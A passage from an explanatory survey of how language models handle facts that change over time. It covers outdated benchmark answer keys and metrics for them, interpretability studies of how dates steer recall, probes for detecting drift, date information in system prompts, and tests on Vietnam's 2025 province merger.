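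The stable facts are useful because a method that pushes a model toward newer answers can also make it abandon old ones that are still true. For example, a prompt that makes a model suspect every office holder has left would score well on a test made up only of changes. However, WikiRecentChanges doesn't score the previous answer separately, so its error rate combines outdated answers with invented ones.

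All of the benchmark's changes happened in 2025, so the same score can mean different things for different models. If a model whose training data ended in 2024 answers wrongly without a passage to read, it lacks the knowledge. The same error from a model like Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data run well past the changes, is more likely a failure to learn or recall the new fact.

### When the answer key is out of date

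A benchmark's reference answers go out of date too. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. The United Nations estimated that India had overtaken China a few weeks before SelfAware came out. Its creators took questions from older benchmarks, so the answer was probably out of date from the start.

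In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in SelfAware and four other widely used benchmarks. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, and on July 18 and 19, 2025, an automated pipeline searched the web for their current answers. For question $i$ of the $N$ time-sensitive questions, let $y_i$ be the benchmark's answer, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat{y}_i$ the answer from the model under test. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

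The Dataset Drift Score is the share of reference answers that are no longer right:

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*].$$

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and loses the point for it:

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i].$$

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the benchmark's:

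$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right).$$

Here is an imaginary benchmark of four questions, written in January 2022 and used on a model in December 2026.

| Question | Benchmark's answer | Current answer | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous country? | China | India | India | Wrong |
| Who is the Pope? | Francis | Leo XIV | Francis | Right |
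| British prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Andy Burnham | Keir Starmer | Wrong |
| Tallest building? | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Right |

Three of the four reference answers are out of date, so DDS is 75 percent. The benchmark marks one currently correct answer wrong, so EMR is 25 percent. The model scores 50 percent against the old answers and also against the current ones, so TAG is zero. TAG can be zero even when the marking is wrong, because here the point the model wrongly loses for India cancels out the one it wrongly gains for Francis.

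EMR also rises as models improve. A perfectly up-to-date model would be marked wrong on every question whose answer has changed, so its EMR would equal the benchmark's DDS.

Jiang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, all small except perhaps GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The last two columns show the lowest and highest results among the eight, in percent for EMR and percentage points for TAG.

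| Benchmark (year) | Questions | Time-sensitive | DDS | EMR | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2 to 19.9 | −3.6 to 8.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6 to 17.1 | −12.4 to 4.9 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5 to 24.1 | −4.0 to 13.0 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1 to 23.1 | −7.5 to 15.6 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5 to 22.5 | 1.4 to 15.9 |

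TAG was positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues take to mean that today's models agree more with current facts than with old answer keys. All 12 exceptions came from the four Llama models, so the result depends a good deal on which models a study includes.

The DDS figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably wrong, because they conflict with other numbers in the same paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8 percent of the time-sensitive questions. It matched only the current answer on 17.1 percent (the EMR), so it matched both the current and reference answers on 60.7 percent. The reference answer can't have drifted on those questions, so DDS can be at most 39.3 percent, but the paper gives 63.8. Similar arithmetic gives at least 35 percent for Natural Questions, where the paper gives 24.2. Both printed figures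 match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same benchmarks to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Even the sound figures may be somewhat high, because a mistaken "current" answer will usually differ from the benchmark's and so look like drift. Three people checked 105 of the answers that the search pipeline found and judged about 90 percent accurate. The paper's reviewers raised the related objection that language models did the sorting, searching and comparing with limited human checks. Jiang and colleagues replied that they had tested each step on a sample, and that people agreed with the model's comparisons of answers 97 percent of the time.

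One reviewer made a more damaging point about how much of each whole benchmark is outdated. Multiplying DDS by the share of time-sensitive questions gives 0.8 percent for TriviaQA, 7.2 percent for TruthfulQA and 8.8 percent for BoolQ. The BoolQ figure uses the doubtful DDS and would be between 4 and 5.5 percent with the corrected range. Jiang and colleagues replied that this measure understates the problem because the bias arises only in the time-sensitive questions, where models regularly lose points for correct answers.

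Both sides are correct, and a formula in the paper's appendix gives the size of the effect. Using current answers would change a model's overall score by $\text{TAG} \times N/M$, where $M$ is the total number of questions in the benchmark. For GPT-4o-mini, the change is about 3 points on TruthfulQA and 0.2 on TriviaQA. An old answer key therefore matters little to a general comparison of models on TriviaQA, but it could reverse the order of two models with close scores on TruthfulQA. It also makes either benchmark a poor test of whether a model is up to date.

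Outdated passages do more harm. BoolQ supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question, and GPT-4o-mini's TAG fell from 4.4 points without the passage to −14.9 with it. One passage, about ITV's former streaming service, describes a paid version without advertisements, and the reference answer is that viewers have to pay. At the time of the study, viewers could watch free with advertisements. BoolQ was meant to test reading, though, so a model that follows the passage is doing what the task requires.

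The reviewers also complained that the paper offered no remedy. It does report that finding current answers to the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions cost $49.53, or about six cents each. Maintainers could afford to do that every few months, though they would also need to pay people to check the results.

### What one accuracy figure hides

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks the newer fact and one that has it but doesn't use it. Asking the same question in a different way can separate the two cases. For example, if a model gives an outdated answer to a plain question but the right answer when the question includes a date, the newer fact was already in its weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found models that rated an earlier office holder above the current one even though they could still recall the current one. Phan and Nguyen found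 that most of the models that knew Vietnam's new provinces still gave the old ones by default.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) compared two datasets that test whether supplying a text can correct a model's answer about a changing fact. One study, which measured how far the text shifted the model's probabilities, found such facts harder to correct than others. The other, which measured how often the model's answer changed, found the opposite. The two measures can give different results because a large shift in probability may still leave the old answer most likely, while a small one can be enough to put the new answer ahead.

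Scoring depends on deciding when two answers are the same. Exact word matching is easy to run, but it marks "Sir Keir Starmer" wrong if the key has "Keir Starmer". A list of aliases fixes that, but a name can be an alias at one time and not at another. "Saigon" is a familiar alternative name for Ho Chi Minh City, and since July 2025 it has also been the official name of a ward inside the city. An alias list without dates would accept it as the city even when the question is about the ward. The former name "Stalingrad" still identifies Volgograd, so accepting it makes sense in a test of geography but not in a test of whether the model knows the current name.

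An answer can also contain both the old and the new name. "Volgograd, formerly Stalingrad" is a better answer than either name alone, but a program that searches for the outdated name would count it as an error. Phan and Nguyen's main score accepts only the new name alone. They report separately how often a model gives only the old name, because those answers don't warn the user of any change. An answer that helpfully gives both names therefore isn't counted as outdated, although it still gets no credit on the main score.

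Many recent benchmarks use a language model to compare answers. Jiang and colleagues told theirs to allow synonyms, abbreviations and different date formats, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1. A model can handle phrasing missing from alias lists, but it has its own training cutoff. If a company changed its name after that date, the scoring model may not recognize that the old and new names refer to the same company and may mark a correct answer wrong. None of these checks on scoring focused on recently changed names, where such errors are most likely.

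Most of the questions also concern well-known people and organizations. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes benchmarks based on Wikidata for favoring popular entities that models easily memorize. A new British prime minister appears in thousands of articles within a day, while a new head of a provincial water authority may appear in two or three all year. A model could do well on questions about prime ministers and still be years out of date on the water authority, where users are also less likely to notice the mistake.

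## How old and new answers coexist in a model's weights

Adding a date to a question sometimes gets a model to give a newer answer it had already learned. Researchers can study how the old and new answers compete in open models, because they can read and change the numbers these models compute while producing an answer.

### How a model recalls a name

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A small model has about 30. Each layer adds something to each vector, so if $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$,

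$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a small network called an MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines the probability of every possible next token.

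*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) summarizes an influential account of recall from a 2023 study by Mor Geva and colleagues. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model's layers first add facts about France to the vector at "France". Information about the relation, "capital of", moves to the final token, where the model extracts "Paris".

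Researchers test such accounts mainly with linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If it can predict something from the vectors, they contain that information, though the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model does use it. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the vector at one token and layer from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

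### Why the old answer stays

Training does not favor erasing old answers. A model that forgot Rishi Sunak had been Britain's prime minister would be bad at predicting 2023 articles about him, so a model predicts best when it retains every prime minister's name and uses the surrounding words to choose among them.

When an undated sentence gives no clue to which name should follow, training favors probabilities that match the proportions in the text. If 100 training passages open with the same undated words, and 70 continue with "Sunak" and 30 with "Starmer", the model does best by giving "Sunak" a probability of 70 percent, no matter who is prime minister when someone asks. "Starmer" becomes the more likely continuation only once the training text includes more passages that continue with his name than with Sunak's.

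A fact can also remain in the weights after a model stops giving it as an answer. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up answering only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 correctly. Yet in the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, a sentence expressing that fact typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. The twenty facts weren't rival answers to one question, so the experiment doesn't show how an old and a new answer compete.

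Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) note in *Where Knowledge Collides* that many studies examine conflicts between a model's memory and text in its prompt, but very few examine conflicts within the memory itself.

### How a date selects one answer

Several clubs can complete the sentence "Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Adding "In 2010" makes the answer Real Madrid, and "In 2020" makes it Juventus. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, identified attention heads that specialize in recalling facts for a given time. Niwa and colleagues later traced how the year determines the answer in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used items from TempLAMA and kept only those for which a model answered correctly for at least two years that have different answers. Their results therefore don't cover cases where the model fails to use the date.

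Researchers prevented one part of the sentence at a time from attending to the year. Blocking the subject's name in the early to middle layers made the right answer less likely, as did blocking the final token from the middle layers onward. Blocking the other words of the relation made little difference. Information about the year therefore travels by two main routes, one through the subject's name and one directly to the final token.

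The year can act through the name by changing the vector at "Ronaldo". Patching that vector from the 2010 sentence into the 2020 sentence would raise Real Madrid's score, lower Juventus's and leave the scores of his other clubs roughly unchanged. Niwa and colleagues found this pattern in all four models. When they instead applied an average shift for each year, computed from other subjects, the effect was at most about a quarter as large, so the vector holds something closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to a general label for 2010.

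On the direct route, the final token receives the year, and the MLPs at that token turn it into a preference for one name. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only this signal from one run to the other, it restored 37 to 49 percent of the difference between the two answers. When they held those MLPs fixed, the transfer restored 1 percent or less. The preference appeared only in the upper layers.

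The effects of the two routes are roughly additive. In three models, the sum of their separate effects was within 5 percent of their combined effect, and in the fourth it was 7 percent lower. The models used both routes for most questions, but each route's share depended on the relation. The route through the name accounted for 64 to 75 percent of the combined effect for political and other positions, and 20 to 46 percent for sports teams.

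All the test sentences began with the year. A token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so the year can affect the answer through the entity's name only if it comes before the name. The prompt's format also seems to matter. Elbadry and colleagues patched models fine-tuned for conversation. In Llama-2 and Mistral, they found the year's influence at the entity's name. In Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and two Gemma models, patching the name did almost nothing, and the final token carried nearly all of the effect. They attribute this to the chat format of those four models, which adds several tokens just before the answer, giving the information another place to collect.

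### When the newer answer is there but loses

A plain question gives the model no year to work with. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues looked for facts on which the older answer then wins although the newer one is available. They call this parametric temporal conflict. Let $q$ be a plain question, such as "Who is the head coach of Inter Milan?", and let $q_t$ be the same question with a date from the newer holder's tenure ("As of 2020, who was ..."). The score $s(a, x)$ is the average log-probability per token of the name $a$ after the prompt $x$. A conflict requires both

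$$s(a_{\text{old}}, q) > s(a_{\text{new}}, q) \quad\text{and}\quad s(a_{\text{new}}, q_t) > s(a_{\text{old}}, q_t).$$

The formal definition requires the newer name to be much more likely in the second comparison, but the counts include every case where it was more likely by any margin.

The second condition alone might let in names the model barely recognizes. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a filter for recoverable knowledge, which keeps a fact only if $s(a_{\text{new}}, q_t) \geq -3$, or an average probability of at least about 5 percent per token. The test is fairly lenient because the later tokens of a name are easy to predict from the first ones.

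The dataset contains 8,746 transitions between consecutive office holders, taken from Wikidata and dated between 2010 and 2024. The offices are heads of state, heads of government (including many local ones), chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. In each transition, the old holder had served at least 180 days, and the gap or overlap between the two holders was at most 60 days. The four models were base models. The last four columns below give the percentage of conflict cases in which each change made the newer name more likely than the older one.

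| Model | Facts kept by the filter | Conflicts among these | Date prefix | Patching one layer | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

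The date prefix put "In 2020:" before the plain question. Its success is less surprising than it looks, because Hossain and colleagues had selected cases where a differently worded date had already made the newer name win. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact is a more informative comparison, and it recovered the newer name in only 15 to 42 percent of cases.

The "newer" holder in that comparison may also have been replaced long ago. One record covers France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. Emmanuel Macron has been president since 2017, so both names are wrong answers to "Who is the head of state of France?" A model could rank Macron far above both and still count as having a conflict. The 4 to 10 percent in the table therefore measures how often models prefer the earlier of two successive holders. Outdated answers to questions about today may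 be more or less common.

Some of the effect could be noise. Across all 8,746 records, adding the date moved 2.4 percent of the smallest model's answers from the older name to the newer one. The paper's totals with and without the date imply that about 1.9 percent moved the other way, toward the wrong name. For Llama, the figures were 7.3 and 2.8 percent. If a date moves almost as many answers to the older name as to the newer one, many of the changes probably come from pairs of names that were nearly tied, where any rewording could change which name the model preferred. The evidence for real conflicts is therefore weak in the smallest model and much stronger in Llama.

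The overlap between models is evidence that the conflicts aren't all noise. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, and the two Qwen models shared 38. If each model's conflicts fell at random, the expected overlaps would be about 38 and 8, so both pairs shared about five times as many as expected. Something about the facts themselves makes a conflict more likely. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models with similarly recent training data agree more than models from the same family, but Mistral and Llama also had more conflicts to share than the Qwen models did. Relative to chance, the two pairs agreed about equally, so the overlaps don't favor either training date or model family as an explanation.

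The amount of text about each holder may partly explain the conflicts. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which were recent enough that less text had been written about the successor. Llama, whose training data run later, also had many for changes from 2022 to 2024. Conflict rates were highest for heads of state, reaching 23.5 percent in Llama before filtering, perhaps because there is far more text about a former president than about a former coach. Hossain and colleagues didn't count mentions in the training data, so they couldn't test this directly.

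### Moving the preference from inside

In the patching experiment, Hossain and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from the dated run into the plain one. Patching worked best near the end of each model, and in Llama it worked best at the last layer. The vector at that depth already determines most of what comes next, so copying it copies much of the dated answer, and a high success rate there doesn't show where a preference is stored. The low rates in earlier layers are more informative. Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60 percent of layers, which fits Niwa and colleagues' finding that a preference for one name forms late at the final token.

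The learned direction comes from averaging the difference that a date makes to the vector,

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_q\left[h(q_t) - h(q)\right].$$

Hossain and colleagues added a multiple of Δ to the vector for the plain question, so the model received the average effect of a date without seeing one. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. Δ recovered far more than the random vector in the two Qwen models, especially the 7-billion-parameter one, where the figures were 62 and 18 percent. In Mistral the gap was only five percentage points. The random vector still reversed the model's preference in up to 31 percent of cases, so that preference was often slight.

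On office holders not used to compute Δ, the edit recovered 32 to 54 percent of conflicts. It also changed 15 to 22 percent of the answers that had no conflict, which is far too many for a practical correction.

These results concern which of two names is more probable. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, the models produced the newer name in only 1 to 15 percent of test cases with the date prefix and 0 to 21 percent with the plain question. Base models often continue with something else, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Tests of deployed chatbots, such as those about Vietnam's merged provinces, are better evidence that users encounter the same preference for old answers.

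### Five kinds of answer and a probe for drift

Conflicts arise only when the model has learned the newer answer. If a fact changed after the training cutoff, the model has no newer answer to recover. Elbadry and colleagues asked whether a model's vectors contain any sign that such a fact has changed. They sorted the answers to their 3,511 questions into five main categories. The two imaginary models that are asked about the British prime minister in December 2026 can illustrate these categories. Model A's training data end in December 2025 and Model B's in September 2026.

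| Category | Has the fact drifted? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Model B: Burnham |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Model B: Starmer |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Model A: Sunak |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Model A: Starmer |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who matches no recorded holder | Model A: someone who never held the office |

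The most common outcome was an error outside these categories, about a fact that had not drifted. These errors made up 46 to 76 percent of answers, depending on the model. All six models are small (2 to 9 billion parameters), with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, so they often didn't know the answer in the first place.

The drift probe tries to predict whether the fact has changed, whatever the model answers. Elbadry and colleagues recorded the residual-stream vector $h$ at the first token of each answer and trained a linear probe to compute

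$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. In the main test they used only questions about years after the model's cutoff year. Otherwise, the probe could have done well just by learning that questions about later years more often involve drifted facts.

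The drift probe had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on the six models, while methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen drifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen undrifted one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Confidence doesn't reliably identify outdated answers because a model can give an old name with high confidence. About 31 percent of stale-recall answers had lower first-token uncertainty than the median correct answer. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't help much either, since a model can give the same outdated name every time. Elbadry and colleagues also found that the probe's direction, $w$, was almost perpendicular to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Removing those two directions from the vectors changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002.

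In a simulation, using the probe's scores to choose which 20 percent of the questions to check against Wikidata caught 63 percent of the outdated answers. Choosing by uncertainty about the first token caught 45 percent, and choosing at random caught 20 percent. A developer might use a score like this to decide when a chatbot should search, but would first need a set of facts known to have changed.

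### How a model could signal a change it never read about

A probe cannot extract information about an event that left no trace in the training data, so the drift probe must be detecting something that was available during training and tends to go with later changes.

One candidate is how often a role changes hands. Football clubs replace coaches more often than most countries replace prime ministers, and a model could learn this from old text. Elbadry and colleagues tested the idea with a formula that uses no information from inside the model. If a role changed hands ρ times a year before the cutoff τ, the formula gives the chance of at least one change by the year in the question, $t_q$, as

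$$1 - e^{-\rho(t_q - \tau)}.$$

A club that has changed coach six times in twelve years has ρ = 0.5 changes per year, so the chance that it has changed coach again two years after the cutoff is 63 percent. For a role that has changed hands once in twelve years, the chance is 15 percent. This hazard baseline reached an AUROC of 0.709 on facts with at least one earlier change, much better than any confidence method, while the probe reached 0.905 on the same facts. On the 8 percent of questions about facts with no earlier change, the baseline did no better than chance, but the probe reached 0.777. The type of role doesn't fully explain the probe's performance either. Elbadry and colleagues extended the data to 18 relations and tested the probe on each one after training it on the other 17, and it averaged 0.821.

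The baseline assumes a constant rate of change and ignores when a term is expected to end, so it gives a governor who has just taken office the same chance of being replaced as one who is about to leave. Tom Wolf, whom Llama-2 named as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, had reached the state's limit of two consecutive terms. By the model's cutoff in September 2022, the campaign to replace him was well under way, and the new governor was due to take office in January. A model could have learned from coverage of the campaign that Wolf was leaving, though not that Josh Shapiro would win.

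Fixed terms can't be the whole explanation, because the probe's lead over the baseline was largest for company ownership (0.808 against 0.652), which has no fixed terms. But people can often foresee other changes too, because companies often announce a sale months before it closes, and clubs often announce that a coach will leave at the end of the season. Elbadry and colleagues did not control for this. A useful test would compare scheduled departures with sudden deaths in office, which should be much harder to detect if the probe depends on advance notice.

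Text from close to the cutoff is a third candidate. The average probe score was low for changes well before the cutoff but began to rise for changes shortly before it, when no drift had yet occurred. The probe may be responding partly to thin or mixed evidence about who holds a role. A model's training data may also include some text from after its stated cutoff. To allow for uncertain dates, Elbadry and colleagues removed facts from the probe's training set if moving the cutoff by up to 12 months in either direction would change their label. On the 18 relations, AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840. This shows that a probe can learn from approximate cutoffs, but it doesn't rule out help from late text, because they kept such facts in the test set.

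The amount of dated text matters. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appear near a year or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. None of the six models was trained on Dolma, but it gives a rough idea of what people had written. Time words in the question mattered less. Removing them lowered AUROC from 0.919 to 0.881.

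They compared pairs of models with different training cutoffs. For facts that changed between the two dates, they gave both models the same prompts and scored each with its own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score 97.5 to 99.8 percent of the time. This suggests that the score depends on each model's training data, not just on the prompt.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the paper doesn't state whether the probes were trained on these facts. The largest comparison used 985 questions, or 28 percent of the dataset, but the test set contained only a fifth of the facts. If the probes were trained on many of these facts, they would have learned each model's labels separately.

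The simplest explanation for all these results is that the probe produces something like a forecast. Text written before the cutoff contains evidence about how long a person has served, how secure the position is and when the next election is due. The vectors retain some of that evidence, and the probe uses it to estimate whether the fact has changed. The estimate can be useful even if it contains no information about the change itself.

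### Why detecting conflicts is harder

Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognize conflicts from the plain question, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. It scored 0.60 on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the drift probe scored 0.92 on the version fine-tuned for conversation. At the threshold they used for most tests, the conflict probe caught between 3 and 23 percent of conflicts.

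The two results are compatible because the probes were trained to predict different things. Drift means that the correct answer changed after the cutoff, usually to one the model never learned. A conflict requires the model to have learned the newer answer and to rank it below the older one. Drift can be partly predictable from features that many facts share, such as how long someone has held an office or whether an election is approaching, so a probe trained on some facts can work on others. Whether a conflict occurs depends on how strongly the model favors one particular name over another. When the two are close, small differences in wording can change which name ranks higher, and therefore the label the probe is supposed to predict. Only 6 records produced a conflict in all four models.

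The drift probe also had more information, because it read the vector after the model had begun answering a question that included a year. The conflict probe read the vector at the end of an undated question, before the model had produced any name. Conflicts were also rare, with only 123 to 399 examples in the training set for each model.

Hossain and colleagues first got scores of 0.60 to 0.69 when they let records about the same country or company appear in both training and test data. The scores fell when they kept all records about a given country or company in only one of the two sets, so the earlier probe had partly learned which countries and companies had conflicts.

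A chatbot might be able to add a date to every question without first detecting conflicts, because the date prefix left 93 to 98 percent of conflict-free answers unchanged. But Hossain and colleagues chose each date from the newer holder's known tenure, whereas a chatbot normally has only today's date, which may be later than anything in its training data.

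## Telling a model the date: tests on Vietnam's merged provinces

A model has no clock, so a chatbot can give today's date only if its prompt supplies it. Developers usually put the date in instructions the user never sees, some distance from the question.

### What developers write into the prompt

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page from its Indonesian-language documentation, gives the English system prompt for that model as of November 9, 2026. The prompt sets the reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026 and has a slot for the current date and time. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. If asked about current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, warn that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3*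 (2024) has nearly the same sentence about answering as a well-informed person, with August 2023 as the cutoff.

A system prompt can also tell a model about recent events. The one for Opus 5 includes a notice that Anthropic released two other models on June 9, 2026, suspended access to them three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. An older prompt, for Claude 4.6, stated that Donald Trump was the current president. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied this, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

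A fact in the prompt doesn't always override what a model learned in training. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, and advises developers to state that the supplied text is the only source of truth. Google's example is the false claim that crabs never existed, but a true report from after the cutoff can contradict the training data just as directly.

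Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the app prompts don't apply to the API, the connection through which other companies' software reaches a model. That software may still send a date itself. Open models come with a chat template, code that puts a conversation into the model's input format. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always the current one. OpenAI's documented format for its gpt-oss models has one line for the training cutoff and another for the current date. With GPT-4o mini, OpenAI also added a sentence about the cutoff to developers' own system messages. Its representative explained in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* that the model made more mistakes about the past year's events without this sentence.

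### A reform that changed thousands of answers at once

Much of this text concerns events after the cutoff, when a model without search can at best flag that it may be out of date. Phan and Nguyen tested models that had already learned about a change and only had to apply it.

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam went from 63 provinces to 34. It merged 52 of the old ones into 23 and left the other 11 alone. It also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes, townships and urban wards with 3,321 larger units. (Phan and Nguyen call all of these wards.) Every postal address lost its district line. For example, "Bến Nghé Ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City" became "Saigon Ward, Ho Chi Minh City". Only 127 wards kept their name, type and boundaries.

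The correct answers come from the conversion table of Vietnam's statistics office, which lists the old wards that make up each new one. Phan and Nguyen compared this table with a second one, which a programmer had built independently from the government's merger portal. The two tables agreed on 10,564 of the 10,565 pairs of old and new wards in the official table. They settled the remaining disagreements by consulting the legal resolutions, corrected three codes and added one missing pair. They wrote 7,995 questions from fixed templates, without using a language model. For nearly every question whose answer had changed, they also recorded the old answer, so the scoring can separate outdated answers from other errors.

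Phan and Nguyen sorted the wards into four groups, according to whether the province had changed and whether the ward itself had. The wards where neither changed, such as Mù Cả in Lai Châu province, serve as controls. Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang when the two merged. In the other two groups, Vietnam merged, renamed or divided the ward, with or without a change of province.

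Seven small models that didn't know about the reform answered 73 to 91 percent of questions correctly in the first group. Where both province and ward had changed, they got 0 to 1 percent right and gave the pre-reform answer 88 to 95 percent of the time. The questions may exaggerate this contrast, because every one about an unchanged ward contained the correct name, and a model could score well by repeating it. The two mixed groups also can't separate the effect of a changed province from that of a changed ward, because more than half the questions in each asked for a name that stayed the same.

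### One address, three questions

For their main experiment, Phan and Nguyen asked each question in three versions that differed only in their opening words. The first had no temporal cue, the second began with "As of" and a month and year, and the third mentioned the 2025 reorganization. Every dated prompt used the same date, which fell after September 20, 2026, near the time of the tests. A real chatbot could likewise give its model the current date.

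Hòa Hiệp, for example, is a commune in the old Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province. The reform merged that province into Ho Chi Minh City, so the right answer to all three versions is Ho Chi Minh City. The last two columns give the percentage of wards of this kind for which each model named only the new province.

| Cue | Question, in translation | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Which province or city is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province in? | about 0 | about 1 |
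| Date | As of [month and year], which province or city is ... in? | 45 | 20 |
| Reform | After the 2025 reorganization of administrative units, which province or city is ... in? | 68 | 78 |

The last question's success shows that both models had learned about the reform. Phan and Nguyen used that question, which mentions the reform, to test for this knowledge. A model passes if it names only the new province for at least half of 80 wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name.

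Of the 67 models, 20 passed. Two others reached the threshold, but Phan and Nguyen excluded them because more than a fifth of their outputs were empty, so 20 is a minimum. Of the 26 models that the researchers ran on their own or rented machines, only Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B passed.

Fourteen of the 20 models named only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers to the undated questions. This is the temporal default, in which a model that knows the newer state of the world still answers from the older one unless something dates the question. The other six models named only the new province in 24 to 55 percent of their answers. Muse-Glimmer had the highest share, and its chat template had supplied the date. When the question included a date, six of the 20 models named only the new province every time.

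The undated question about Hòa Hiệp names a province and then asks for the province, so a model might just copy the name. Phan and Nguyen also asked without the province, using only combinations of ward and district that occur once in the country. In that test, 19 of the 20 models named only the new province at most 11 percent of the time, so they were recalling the old map rather than copying it from the question.

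Phan and Nguyen don't explain the default, since they had no access to the training data. The most obvious explanation is that people have written about the 63 provinces for years and the 34 for only a short time, so most of the training text still uses the old map. The default looks like a larger version of the parametric temporal conflict found in base models, and it appears in finished chatbots' written answers, not just in a comparison of probabilities.

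A question that names the old province also makes the reform easier to apply than it would be in practice. A delivery company needs the new ward, and even the best models did much worse when asked for that instead of the new province. With the reform mentioned, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right ward 65 percent of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 46 percent and GPT-6 40 percent. Four other models placed 68 to 84 percent of the wards in the right new province but correctly named at most 4 percent of the new wards. A temporal cue can't supply details that a model never learned.

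### What the researchers decided in advance

A pilot with one model had already suggested the effect when Phan and Nguyen wrote down their criteria, but they did so before scoring the main experiment. Let $A$ be the share of wards for which a model names only the new province. Besides the test of knowledge, $A_{\text{reform}} \geq 0.50$, they required

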